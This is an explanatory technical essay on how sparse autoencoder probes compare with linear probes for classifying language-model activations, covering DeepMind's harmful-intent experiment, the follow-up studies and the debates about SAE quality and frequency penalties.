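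The team was surprised by how well the linear probes did, and expected that they could already monitor the most capable models for unsafe behaviour using little compute. Other results suggest caution about the AUROC of 0.999. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reported that probes for malicious inputs had over 98% accuracy on familiar data, but that their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on unfamiliar data. A badly placed cut-off can greatly reduce accuracy without changing AUROC, so the two measures are not equivalent. DeepMind's training data also included jailbreaks and harmless prompts with alarming words, which may have trained the probe to rely less on wording. Smith and colleagues declined to extrapolate confidently to all out-of-distribution settings, though the wider study by Kantamneni and Engels (2025) had found the same ordering.

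### How a sparse probe can transfer worse

Smith and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pattern that a probe can learn:

- **Noise** predicts the label only in the particular examples used for training.
- **A spurious correlation** also predicts the label in new examples from the same sources, but stops doing so when the sources change.
- **True signal** predicts the label in both familiar and unfamiliar data.

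If the probes had learned noise, they would have done worse on the familiar test set, where both kinds were almost perfect. The gap on out-of-distribution data therefore suggests that the sparse probes relied more on spurious correlations and less on true signal.

An invented example shows how this can happen even with a perfect SAE. Suppose the SAE has one latent for each of five cues: role-play, danger, secrecy, illegality and a wish to hurt someone. In the training data, every harmful request uses a role-play jailbreak. Each one activates the role-play latent at strength 1.5 and the other four at strength 1. Harmless requests activate none of them. A linear classifier that separates these two groups with the widest possible margin weights each latent in proportion to the difference in its activation between the groups, so the weights are in the proportions 1.5, 1, 1, 1 and 1.

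The new data is different. Its harmful requests have the same four real cues but no role-play, while its harmless requests are innocent requests for role-play. A k-sparse probe keeps the k latents with the largest difference in means, starting with role-play. The scores are:

| Latents used | Familiar harmful | Familiar harmless | New harmful | New harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 | 0 | 0 | 2.25 |
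| 2 | 3.25 | 0 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 4.25 | 0 | 2 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 5.25 | 0 | 3 | 2.25 |
| All 5 | 6.25 | 0 | 4 | 2.25 |

Every probe separates the familiar prompts perfectly, but a probe on three or fewer latents ranks the new harmless requests above the new harmful ones. A dense probe on the activations ranks them correctly because it can add up all four real cues, as long as their directions don't interfere with one another.

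The team's prediction fits the opposite arrangement, where the true signal is concentrated in one latent and the spurious patterns are spread over many. Suppose harmful intent has a single latent, which fires at strength 2, and harmful training prompts also have five irrelevant features at strength 1 each. A one-latent probe uses only the harmful-intent latent and transfers perfectly. A dense probe also gives the irrelevant features some weight, so it scores a new harmless request with all five higher than a new harmful request with none of them (5 versus 4).

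### Four possible explanations

The team had assumed that "harmful intent" was a fairly simple combination of basic concepts, such as danger and violence, and that the SAE would have a latent or a small cluster of latents for each. It offered four explanations for the failure:

| What might have gone wrong | What that would imply about SAEs |
|---|---|
| Harmful intent, as the datasets define it, is not a simple function of a few of the model's concepts | Even a perfect SAE would not help. SAEs may have a fundamental problem, or the label may just be fuzzy |
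| The function is simple, but the SAE has not learned the concepts cleanly | Better SAEs could help |
| The dictionary lacks some of the necessary directions, so the probe has to approximate them | Better SAEs could help |
| The SAE has latents for spurious patterns that are as good as its latents for true signal | SAE probes could work well if people removed the spurious latents |

The team guessed that several of these explanations were true at once and found it hard to draw a clear conclusion. The explanations call for different responses, though. Researchers should improve SAEs if the dictionary is poor, but they would need a different method or task if even a perfect dictionary would not help.

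The label could be fuzzy because it depends on the judgement of whoever wrote the labelling rules. The team found this hard to reconcile with the linear probe's success on new datasets. That success is evidence against an arbitrary label, but it is much weaker evidence that the concept is simple, because a concept with many parts can still have a good linear direction. In the invented example, the dense probe adds up four cues.

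The reconstruction results suggest a problem with the SAE's dictionary. A probe that could use every active latent still scored 0.048 lower on out-of-distribution data, so the SAE had discarded or distorted useful information. The experiment cannot distinguish missing directions from badly learned ones, and the scores in the post do not show how much of the sparse probes' gap comes from this loss.

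SAEs can also do worse than linear probes on artificial data. For *SynthSAEBench* (2026), David Chanin and Adrià Garriga-Alonso built synthetic activations from known features and tried to detect when each feature was active. They measured F1, which combines the share of a classifier's detections that are correct with the share of true cases it detects. Linear probes averaged 0.974, and the best SAE design reached about 0.88. Each target was a single feature, so complicated concepts could not explain the gap. However, the linear probes had labels, and the data was not OOD.

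Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled out-of-distribution (OOD) test in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*. They generated activations from known concepts and trained classifiers to detect whether one of those concepts was strong. The training data left out certain combinations of concepts, and the OOD data consisted of those combinations. A classifier could therefore do well in training by tracking a second concept that always appeared with the target, then fail when the target appeared with a third.

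An algorithm given the true dictionary solved for the concepts' strengths separately on each activation. A classifier trained on these strengths was about 97% accurate out of distribution, whether there were 50 concepts or 10,000. SAE latents offered no consistent advantage over the raw activations. Using the same algorithm with the SAE's own dictionary did not close the gap, because better inference did not make up for the many learned directions that were substantially wrong. Smith had used a similar algorithm in 2024 to get better reconstructions from an SAE's dictionary.

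These results make a poor dictionary a credible explanation for at least part of the SAE probes' failure, but they don't establish that a perfect dictionary would have beaten the linear probe at detecting harmful intent. Barin-Pacela and colleagues made their label depend on one concept, and harmful intent may not. Their linear probes also had much more room for improvement than DeepMind's, which had almost none. Theirs scored about 83% out of distribution with up to 500 concepts.

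### Was sparse probing a fair test?

Some readers doubted that the experiment tested SAEs at all. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, had written on X that the early hopes for SAEs included representing concepts crisply and breaking activations down completely. He saw the experiment as a concrete test of those hopes and thought a crisp, complete set of concepts should have done better. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disagreed there and later copied the exchange into the post's comments. Marks argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce sparse probes that generalise substantially better than dense ones. In his view, the team had tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, and that idea could be false however good the SAE was. He considered the negative result valuable but thought it was evidence more about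 the limits of interpretability in general, in a setting where he had seen no strong reason to expect interpretability to help.

Nanda replied that if usefulness is supposed to justify SAEs, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted an SAE score slightly below the linear probe's, but he took a major gap as a sign that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't one of the model's concepts or because the SAEs were bad. He added that the team disagreed about how much weight this experiment deserved.

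Marks is right that a gap for sparse probes does not by itself show that an SAE has missed a concept, because in the role-play example the SAE is perfect and the sparse probe still fails. But his objection does not cover the reconstruction probes. A perfect SAE would reproduce the activations exactly, so a dense probe would work as well on its output as on the originals. The loss of 0.048 is therefore evidence about these particular SAEs, whatever one believes about sparsity and generalisation.

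Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, later tested whether sparse probing can distinguish good SAEs from bad ones. He trained 35 SAEs on synthetic data with known features, measured how closely each dictionary matched the true one, and compared this match with the SAE's sparse probing score. Sparse probing was a reasonable measure of SAE quality on this data. For probes with four latents, the rank correlation between match and score was between 0.65 and 0.76, depending on the type of task, as long as the SAE could be expected to learn at least some of the target features.

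However, sparse probing stopped distinguishing between SAEs well before they were perfect. With 16 latents, almost every SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, yet the average match between learned and true directions was only 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is perfect. By analogy, DeepMind's sparse probes scoring near-perfectly on familiar prompts does not show that the dictionary was good. Chanin compared SAEs with one another on familiar data, so his audit does not answer Marks's question of whether good SAEs should beat linear probes on out-of-distribution data.

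Marks proposed a test he considered fairer, in which people use their understanding of the latents to decide which ones a probe may use. In the invented example, someone who noticed the role-play latent could remove it, and the one-latent probe would then transfer correctly. He and his colleagues had done something similar with a classifier that predicts people's professions from their biographies. By removing latents related to gender, they reduced its reliance on gender without data that separated gender from profession. Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, so the task was easier than it had seemed.

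The DeepMind team thought it had in effect already removed spurious latents, because it had used SAEs to find and correct accidental differences between its harmful and harmless data. These corrections also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to SAEs. But the invented example would require removing the latents for particular jailbreaks, which goes further than correcting differences in formatting.

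A standard benchmark automates a version of Marks's test. It removes the latents most associated with a spurious pattern and measures how much less a classifier depends on that pattern. Chanin found that, at the benchmark's usual setting, an SAE with the exact true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The benchmark selects latents by their effect on a probe rather than by human judgement, so its failure does not show that the version Marks had in mind would fail.

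Another commenter objected that SAE probes start at a disadvantage. The commenter argued that an SAE's latents contain strictly less information than the activations because the SAE reconstructs the activations imperfectly. The commenter also called the latents "basically linear" and concluded that an SAE probe can learn only some of the functions a linear probe can learn.

The claim about information is largely right, since the latents are computed from the activations and cannot contain information the activations lack. The reconstruction probes give a rough idea of how much losing information hurts performance. The drop was tiny on familiar data and considerable out of distribution. But discarding information can also help a probe generalise if that information is spurious, which was the reason for trying sparse probes.

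The claim about functions is wrong, because an SAE's encoder is not linear. Suppose an activation is a single number x, and one latent fires when x is above 1 while another fires when x is below −1. Adding their outputs gives a score that is high at both extremes and zero in between, which no linear function of x can do. The difference could matter in large models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues calculated that if a model represents a million concepts, with 100 active at once, recovering them takes about 920 dimensions with a nonlinear method and about 20,000 with a linear one. The linear probe's score shows that a linear method was enough to detect harmful intent on this data.

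The same commenter also suggested that the model might have its own concept that overlaps heavily with harmful intent but differs from the one in the datasets. An SAE could identify the model's concept correctly and still perform worse than a probe trained on the human labels. The model's concept might nevertheless be more useful for understanding the model. The commenter therefore proposed predicting what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading only part of it. The team had deliberately kept its labels independent of refusal. That made sense for a monitor, which has to recognise a harmful request even when the model would answer it, but it meant that the experiment did not test whether SAEs help to predict the model's behaviour.

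## The other experiments in the March 2025 post: chat training, dataset errors and overactive latents

The SAE probes' weak results on harmful requests might have come from training the SAEs on the wrong kind of text, which would not count against SAEs in general. Smith and colleagues tested this explanation in the March 2025 post. They also described an error that SAEs helped them find in their own data, a flaw in the usual way of scoring latents, and a change to SAE training that suppresses latents that fire too often.

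### Training on conversations

The Gemma Scope release by Lieberum and colleagues included some SAEs for Gemma 2 9B IT, the chat model in the harmful-intent experiment. To train them, the team ran the chat model on pretraining data, the general text from which a language model first learns, formatted as though a user had typed it. The SAEs were therefore not trained on rollouts, the replies a model generates in a conversation. An SAE has a limited number of latents, and training fits them to reduce the loss on the training data, so a concept that matters mainly in conversations might have no latent.

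Lewis Smith, Arthur Conmy and Callum McDougall tried two remedies, training new SAEs from scratch on chat data alone and fine-tuning the existing SAEs on chat data. Both improved the SAE probes by about the same amount, but the probes still performed worse than the dense linear probe. According to the post's summary, fine-tuning closed about half the gap.

They then varied the fine-tuning in several ways:

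- They started from SAEs trained on the base model (the version before chat training) or from those trained on the chat model.
- They started from an SAE that had not finished its original training, so that fine-tuning did not add to the total number of training steps.
- They first reset a proportion of the latents to random values, in case the existing latents were all "already taken" and could not adapt to chat.
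- They added the probes' own prompts to the fine-tuning data, in varying numbers of copies.

None of this made a clear difference to the probes. The result for the added prompts is the most informative, because those prompts should have helped if the SAEs had failed only for lack of relevant data. But Smith and colleagues thought their set-up might be too noisy to show small differences, and that a larger probing dataset might reveal them.

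Auto-interpretability scores were slightly higher when the team started from the base model's SAEs and didn't reset any latents. Resetting latents could lower the scores, perhaps because fine-tuning was too short to train the replacements properly. The team recommended training an SAE on pretraining data and then fine-tuning it on a little chat data. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) did this for the chat models in *Gemma Scope 2*, using prompts from two public collections and replies that the Gemma 3 models generated.

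### The question-mark latent

SAEs were more helpful for finding mistakes in the probes' training data. In an early version of the experiment, the team looked for the latents that best separated the harmful prompts in HarmBench from the harmless ones in Alpaca. One of the best seemed to respond to question marks. The team checked the prompts and found that the harmful ones were all instructions, whereas Alpaca included questions. It also found other accidental differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets, and standardised the formatting to remove them.

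A linear probe can rely on an error like this without anyone noticing. Suppose, in a simplified case, that every harmful training prompt has a "danger" feature at strength 1 and no question mark, while every harmless one has a question mark at strength 1 and no danger. The linear classifier that separates them with the widest margin gives danger a weight of +1 and question marks a weight of −1. It classifies the training data perfectly, but it gives a dangerous question a score of 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a harmless instruction with neither feature. If the team removes the question marks before training, the probe can use only the danger feature, and the same two prompts score 1 and 0. Smith and colleagues presumed that their linear probes would have learned such patterns from the uncorrected data, so the SAEs may have contributed to the near-perfect score.

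It is less clear that finding the error required an SAE. Counting question marks would have exposed it, but someone would have had to think of counting them. The team was unsure whether it would have noticed the error using linear probes alone, but thought it could plausibly have found it without SAEs given more time. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found such errors about as well with simple methods that do not use SAEs, such as reading the texts that a linear probe scores highest. Marks considered this arguably an interpretability technique too, so he thought its success mostly shifted credit from SAEs to other interpretability methods.

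The SAE can belong to a different model from the one the probe will monitor. A researcher could run a dataset through Gemma 2, inspect the latents of its free SAEs, and correct the data before training a probe on a larger model. This avoids the expense of training new SAEs, but it limits what the success shows about interpretability. The team learned a fact about two collections of prompts from the question-mark latent, and said that SAEs had been useful here for investigating datasets as much as models.

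### Weighting scores by frequency

Comparing SAEs by their auto-interpretability scores raised another problem. In the team's version of the scoring, a language model predicts only a latent's peak strength in each passage, and the score is a rank correlation. Researchers usually average the scores over latents, counting each latent once.

McDougall pointed out that this average can hide a serious defect. Suppose an SAE has 10,000 latents. Of these, 9,900 fire on 0.01% of tokens and score 0.9, and the other 100 fire on 50% of tokens and score 0.1. The plain average is

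$$\frac{9{,}900 \times 0.9 + 100 \times 0.1}{10{,}000} \approx 0.89$$

But on an average token, about one of the 9,900 readable latents is active (9,900 × 0.0001 = 0.99), compared with 50 of the unreadable ones. A person who typed in a sentence and looked at the active latents would find almost nothing that made sense. Weighting each latent's score s_i by its firing frequency p_i takes account of this:

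$$\frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i} = \frac{0.99 \times 0.9 + 50 \times 0.1}{0.99 + 50} \approx 0.12$$

McDougall also described an extreme case. An SAE could use most of its latents to detect particular pairs of adjacent tokens and leave the rest of the reconstruction to a small group of latents that nobody can interpret. With enough token-pair latents, the plain average would be excellent.

The team could also have missed the defect in its earlier evaluation. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had asked human raters to judge 405 latents, 135 of them from JumpReLU SAEs, and found the three designs they compared similarly interpretable. Since overactive latents made up under 0.06% of a dictionary, a random sample of 135 would have less than a one-in-ten chance of including any. But 0.06% of a 131,072-latent dictionary is 79 latents, and if each fires on more than 10% of tokens, they account for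 at least eight of the latents active on an average token. These SAEs had an L0 below 100, so that is more than 8% of the active latents.

Frequency-weighted scores depend on the test passages, because a latent's frequency varies with the text. For example, a latent common in chat counts for more when the passages are chats. McDougall recommended reporting the weighted average in addition to the unweighted one.

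### Why an L0 penalty allows overactive latents

When Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced JumpReLU SAEs, they expected that changing the loss could reduce the number of latents that activate very often. Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith tried this in the March 2025 post. They first explained why the existing penalty does not prevent such latents.

The L0 penalty on one token is λ times the number of active latents. Training averages it over a batch of B tokens. If p_i is the fraction of those tokens on which latent i fires, and the SAE has M latents, the average is

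$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\lambda\,\|f(x_b)\|_0 \;=\; \lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i \;=\; \lambda M\,\bar{p}$$

where p̄ is the mean firing frequency. Counting the active latents token by token gives the same total as counting the firings latent by latent, so the penalty depends only on the mean. Consider two SAEs with 1,000 latents each. In the first, every latent fires on 1% of tokens. In the second, ten latents fire on 50% of tokens and the other 990 on about 0.5%. Both have an L0 of 10 and incur the same penalty. If the second reconstructs activations slightly better, training will favour it.

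The same argument applies to TopK SAEs, because setting K also fixes only the average. But TopK SAEs have no sparsity penalty to modify, whereas a JumpReLU SAE can be trained with any penalty that depends on how often its latents fire.

The team's replacement, the quadratic-frequency penalty, keeps the L0 term and adds a term proportional to the mean of the squared frequencies. An adjustable frequency scale, here called p₀, sets the point at which the second term starts to dominate. A penalty with these properties is

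$$\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{M} p_i\left(1+\frac{p_i}{p_0}\right)$$

When a latent fires much less often than p₀, the bracket is close to 1 and the penalty is nearly the same as under L0, but when it fires much more often, the penalty grows with the square of its frequency. With p₀ = 0.1, the first SAE in the example has a penalty of 11λ and the second about 35λ. At this p₀, one more firing adds 11 times as much to the penalty as under L0 if the latent already fires on half of all tokens, but only 1.2 times as much if it fires on 1%.

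Keeping the linear term preserves rare latents, because each of their firings still incurs at least the ordinary penalty. Penalising only the squares would be simpler, but it would eliminate rare latents along with the overactive ones. The sum of the squares equals M times (p̄² + the variance of the frequencies), so at a fixed mean this penalty pushes every latent towards the same frequency.

### What the new penalty changed

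The team used chat data to train SAEs with 131,000 latents on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B IT, and compared SAEs using the new penalty with standard JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs.

| Measure | Result with the quadratic-frequency penalty |
|---|---|
| Reconstruction at a given L0 | Slightly worse than standard JumpReLU, but still favourable compared with TopK and Gated |
| Firing frequencies | Largely eliminated high-frequency latents, with little effect on the rest of the distribution |
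| Plain average interpretability | No clear pattern; Gated and TopK slightly ahead |
| Frequency-weighted interpretability | Tended to beat standard JumpReLU; Gated seemed best at low L0 |

The small loss in reconstruction was unsurprising, since training no longer minimised L0 directly. In nearly all the other SAEs, frequency-weighted interpretability fell as L0 rose. With the new penalty, it began to rise again beyond a certain L0, and the team had no good explanation for this. The team did not test the new SAEs on a downstream task such as steering or probing, so the experiment does not show whether they are more useful.

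### Removing bad latents or splitting them

A reader commenting on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, the part of the post that introduces the penalty, objected that the penalty was ad hoc. The usual sparsity loss is related to the length of the shortest description of the activations, which is at least a coherent quantity to minimise, but the reader saw no comparable reason to care about the spread of firing frequencies. The overactive latents might also be legitimate. Some of what a model represents may be present on most tokens and take several dimensions to describe, so its latents would fire often and look meaningless individually. Forcing an SAE to break them into rarer latents could raise its interpretability scores while making it a less accurate account of the model.

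The reader then acknowledged that the team had raised much the same doubts in its conclusions. Splitting is a real risk because it can lower the penalty without making the model any easier to understand. Suppose one unreadable latent that fires on 50% of tokens becomes ten unreadable latents that fire on 5% each, with no overlap. The L0 is unchanged, but with p₀ = 0.1, the penalty above falls from 3λ to 0.75λ.

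Frequency-weighted scoring partly guards against mistaking this for progress. If the ten pieces are as unreadable as the original, they have the same total weight and the same low score, so the average does not change. The improvement over standard JumpReLU is therefore evidence that the penalty did more than split latents, but it is weak evidence because narrower latents may be easier to explain even when they are arbitrary fragments of something larger.

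In one reply, the team called it "pretty plausible" that something pathological was happening. It was sharing an idea that others might find useful, and would probably have checked it more thoroughly if it had continued working on SAEs. In another reply, the team agreed that ad hoc definitions are dangerous but defended ad hoc training procedures, which have often worked surprisingly well in machine learning as long as researchers measure what they care about. The reader agreed with the principle but doubted that auto-interpretability scores measure what researchers care about. The team's results make that doubt hard to answer, since those scores were its only evidence that the new latents were better.

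The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* supports the view that overactive latents are meaningful. Most of them had a partner that points in the opposite direction and never fires at the same time. Such pairs are expected if the model stores a quantity that can be positive or negative, because a latent's strength cannot go below zero and the SAE needs one latent for each sign. When the researchers retrained an SAE from a different random start, the individual overactive latents changed, but together they covered the same part of the activation space. This suggests that the model uses that space, even if the SAE's choice of directions within it is arbitrary.

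McDougall and colleagues nevertheless kept a version of the frequency penalty for Gemma Scope 2. They combined it with a different main penalty, which steers each SAE towards a chosen L0. An aggressive setting eliminated every latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens. Among the remaining latents, those that fired more often were still slightly less interpretable.

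## What other groups' tests found at the same time

SAEs might have been a poor match for detecting harmful requests in particular, so Smith and colleagues considered their result alongside studies of other tasks, most of which also had negative results for SAEs. Not all of these studies were independent of the DeepMind team. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda co-wrote the largest, by Kantamneni and colleagues, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in July 2025, and Arthur Conmy co-wrote the one on unlearning.

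### 113 classification tasks

Subhash Kantamneni and Joshua Engels of MIT led the study under Nanda's supervision. They expected SAE probes to do worse than dense probes when good training data was plentiful, because an SAE discards some information. But they hoped that when a dense probe was hard to train, the benefit of using a small set of meaningful latents would outweigh that loss.

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, happy tweets, basketball players, and pairs of sentences where the second follows logically from the first. For each prompt, they recorded Gemma 2 9B's activations at layer 20 on the last token. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 latents from Gemma Scope, picked by difference in means. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations, including small neural networks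 and boosted decision trees. The simplest of these, logistic regression (an ordinary linear probe), was most often the best.

They then measured how much a practitioner would gain from having SAE probes as an extra option. The practitioner trains every available method, keeps the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and uses it on the test data. If P is the set of baselines, the gain is

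$$\text{gain} = \text{AUROC}^{\text{test}}_{P\,\cup\,\text{SAE}} - \text{AUROC}^{\text{test}}_{P}$$

where each term is the test score of the method that did best in validation. This gain can be negative, as an example with invented scores shows:

| | Baseline, validation | SAE, validation | Baseline, test | SAE, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Dataset B | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.86 |

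The practitioner picks the baseline on dataset A and the SAE probe on dataset B, for an average test score of 0.88. Without the SAE probe, the average would have been 0.90. A researcher who took the higher test score on each dataset would get 0.91 and report a gain, but nobody can choose that way in practice.

With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this result and thought SAEs would do better under harder conditions.

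### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

They varied three things:

| Condition | What changed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Data scarcity | Number of training examples | 2 to 1,024 |
| Class imbalance | Share of examples with the label "yes" | 5% to 95% |
| Label noise | Share of training labels flipped at random | 0% to 50% |

SAE probes did not meaningfully improve results on average at any point in these ranges. They also did not help on Llama 3.1 8B, a model from a different company with SAEs from a different group.

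The selection rule may have disadvantaged SAEs somewhat. The practitioner chose among several SAE probes, each of which could get a lucky validation score. With very few training examples, most methods scored perfectly in validation, and the rule broke these ties in favour of an SAE probe. But the rule does not explain the result, because Kantamneni and colleagues also compared the best SAE probe from standard conditions directly with the best baseline, and SAE probes still did worse. They used a direct comparison for label noise too, since a practitioner with bad labels would also have bad validation data.

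A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the 2025 forum post in which Kantamneni and Engels summarised the paper, raised a more basic objection. Kantamneni and Engels had chosen layer 20 because the baselines did best there on average. The commenter argued that if the model represents a concept cleanly only at another layer, even a perfect SAE has no latent for it at layer 20, while a dense probe can still combine many features loosely related to the concept. The commenter proposed letting every method use a range of layers. Another commenter called this a fair point but doubted that it would make much difference, and the paper does not settle the question.

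Kantamneni and colleagues also tested eight SAE designs on a smaller Gemma model. The designs ranged from the original 2023 ReLU version to one from December 2024, and included DeepMind's Gated and JumpReLU designs. The newer designs reconstruct activations better at a given sparsity, which is the field's main measure of progress, but probes built on them were only slightly better, and the trend was not statistically significant.

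### The living-room latent

To test the probes on unfamiliar data, they built or borrowed test sets for eight of the tasks. Two were deliberately extreme versions of standard language tests. Three had prompts translated into other languages, and three had people's names altered or historical figures replaced with cartoon characters. Logistic regression generalised better than the SAE probe overall, as the linear probe did in DeepMind's harmful-intent experiment.

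One of these tasks shows a cause of the failure that DeepMind's experiment could not isolate. On the task of detecting the phrase "living room", one latent had an almost perfect AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations. Kantamneni and colleagues had the phrase translated into 15 languages and found that the latent fired most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one. The latent represented an English phrase, which is narrower than its description suggested ("mentions of living rooms or parlors").

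Gemma Scope's training text was mainly English, so translation is an especially hard test for these SAEs and may account for much of the gap. In earlier work by the same researchers on the same kinds of shift, the SAE probes did much worse than the baselines on translations, while most of the other differences were within the margin of error.

The researchers also examined whether spurious latents explained the SAE probes' poor transfer. They took three tasks on which the probes had transferred badly and had one language model describe the top eight latents for each. Another language model ranked these latents by relevance, with instructions to put spurious ones low. This automates the fairer test that Sam Marks proposed.

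On two of the tasks, keeping only the top-ranked latent instead of all eight raised the out-of-distribution AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052. The third task, recognising politicians, seemed to need all eight. Both gains were much smaller than the drop from familiar to unfamiliar data, so removing spurious latents would not have made up for that drop. The ranking was also imperfect. For "living room", the lowest-ranked latent, described as being about laboratory equipment, transferred slightly better than any of the others, with an AUROC of 0.648.

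### Bad grammar and final full stops

SAEs looked more promising for finding faults in datasets, which DeepMind had also found them useful for. In CoLA, a well-known dataset of sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text often disagreed with the labels, and in those cases the latent was often right. For instance, CoLA labels "An example of these substances be tobacco" as grammatical.

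Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models label 1,000 sentences from CoLA and treated the majority label as correct. By this standard, 25% of CoLA's own labels were wrong. CoLA's creators had found 13% disagreement in a similar check with human judges, so the language models may have been too strict.

On the sentences with wrong labels, the single latent was more accurate than a probe on 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression. A single latent has little freedom to fit bad labels. But all three were about equally accurate across all the sentences when scored against the corrected labels, so the latent must have been less accurate than the other two on the sentences that CoLA had labelled correctly. For example, if it was 15 percentage points more accurate on the mislabelled quarter, it would have to be about 5 points less accurate on the rest.

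Logistic regression could also expose the bad labels. The researchers checked the sentences labeled grammatical that it most confidently classified as ungrammatical. Most were in fact ungrammatical, including the tobacco sentence.

The researchers found a different fault in a dataset for telling human writing from ChatGPT's. One latent separated the two with an AUROC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on punctuation. ChatGPT's texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. The latent's automatic description, "statistical or numerical data and measurements", did not reveal this, so the researchers had to look at where it fired. They later ran the logistic regression classifier over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text and found that it also responded most strongly to punctuation.

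In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels still considered this kind of work the best current case for SAEs. They said that looking up a latent on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAEs, was considerably easier than building the baseline check. They also doubted that the baseline would work when the spurious pattern was the second or third most important one the probe used, because a linear probe combines everything it uses into one direction. They did not test either advantage, for example by giving researchers with and without SAEs the same faulty dataset and a deadline.

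### Biology misuse and evidence spread over a prompt

In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) had found that SAE probes were slightly better than probes on raw activations at detecting biology-related misuse in a synthetic dataset. They max-pooled the SAE latents, keeping each one's highest value in the prompt, so the probe could use evidence from every token. For the baseline, they max-pooled each entry of the raw activations in the same way.

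Kantamneni and colleagues thought max-pooling handicapped the baseline, even though both methods used it. A latent is zero unless its concept seems to be present, so its maximum across tokens is informative, but a single entry of an activation vector usually has no such meaning. Suppose a prompt has two tokens with activations (3, −1) and (−1, 3), and the probe detects a concept by subtracting the second entry from the first. The first token scores 4, a clear detection. Max-pooling each entry separately gives (3, 3), which scores 0, so the probe misses the concept.

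They built a better baseline that learns which tokens to look at, much as a language model's attention does. With x_t for the activation on token t, its score is

$$\sum_t a_t\,(x_t\cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q}}$$

The vector v detects the concept and q sets the weight a_t of each token. If x·v is 0, 4 and 0 for three tokens and x·q is 0, 3 and 0, the middle token gets a weight of 0.91 and the total score is 3.6. A probe on the last token alone would score 0.

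| Comparison | Share of datasets on which the SAE probe won |
|---|---|
| Last-token SAE probe against last-token baselines | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled SAE probe against last-token baselines | 19.6% |
| Best SAE probe against best baseline, each with or without pooling | 8.7% |

With pooling, SAE probes therefore seemed to win almost nine times as often, until the baseline could use the whole prompt too. These percentages come from small counts. The paper reports a sample of 60 random datasets, but its detailed results list 46, and the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. In one of the clearer cases, deciding whether a place in New York is in Manhattan, logistic regression on the last token scored 0.780, the best SAE probe 0.805 and the attention-style probe 0.872.

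The Anthropic result could still be right. Kantamneni and colleagues did not have its dataset and could not rule out that it was one of the few on which SAE probes really do perform better. Smith and colleagues had seen only a small benefit from max-pooling on harmful requests and guessed that an attention-style probe would also do well on them.

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant and colleagues, 2025) also found that SAE probes did better than baselines, on safety-related datasets. Those probes pooled over the prompt, used all the latents, and set each latent to 1 or 0 depending on whether it passed a threshold. But the baselines again used only one token. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried the same thresholding, it made their SAE probes worse.

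### How a favourable result became an unfavourable one

A few months before the paper, Kantamneni and Engels wrote a forum post about an early version of the study, after a two-week research sprint. The post covered just over 60 datasets and concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to practitioners' tools.

| | Earlier forum post | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | SAE probes won 27% of comparisons over all training sizes, and 35% with fewer than 34 examples | No average gain |
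| Label noise | SAE probes won on more than 40% of datasets with 30% of labels flipped, and on more than 60% with heavier noise | No average gain |
| Class imbalance | No advantage | No average gain |
| Unfamiliar data | Mostly no clear difference, but much worse on translations | Baseline better overall |
| Faults in datasets | SAEs found them | Logistic regression found them too |

The post had mostly counted wins. A method can win a third of the time and still be a bad choice if nobody can predict when it will win, or if its losses are larger than its gains. The post noted that the margins of SAE probes' wins and losses were both largest when there was little training data.

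*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how the two researchers' early positive results did not hold up. They had been excited about wins on very noisy data, but when they chose methods by validation score, they could not reliably pick the better one. They concluded that their earlier successes had probably been luck. They had thought that only SAE probes could find spurious patterns until Nanda suggested running logistic regression on ordinary text as a sanity check. The multi-token result shrank when they built the attention-style baseline. They wrote that they had wanted SAEs to win, which makes it unlikely that they set out to find a negative result.

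The reason for the change in the label noise result is less clear than this account suggests, because the two comparisons used different SAEs. The earlier one used an SAE with a million latents and kept the top 100, while the paper used one with 16,000 latents and kept 128. The paper's detailed results still show the SAE probe ahead on many individual datasets, though it does badly on others as the noise increases.

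Smith and colleagues said the study found an advantage for SAE probes when labels were highly corrupted, and possibly when data was scarce. That description fits the earlier post better than the paper, so on this point the DeepMind team's account was more favorable to SAEs than the published evidence.

### Unlearning, steering and deception

A probe only reads a model's activations. SAEs might be more useful for changing what a model does, because each latent has a direction that a researcher can add or remove.

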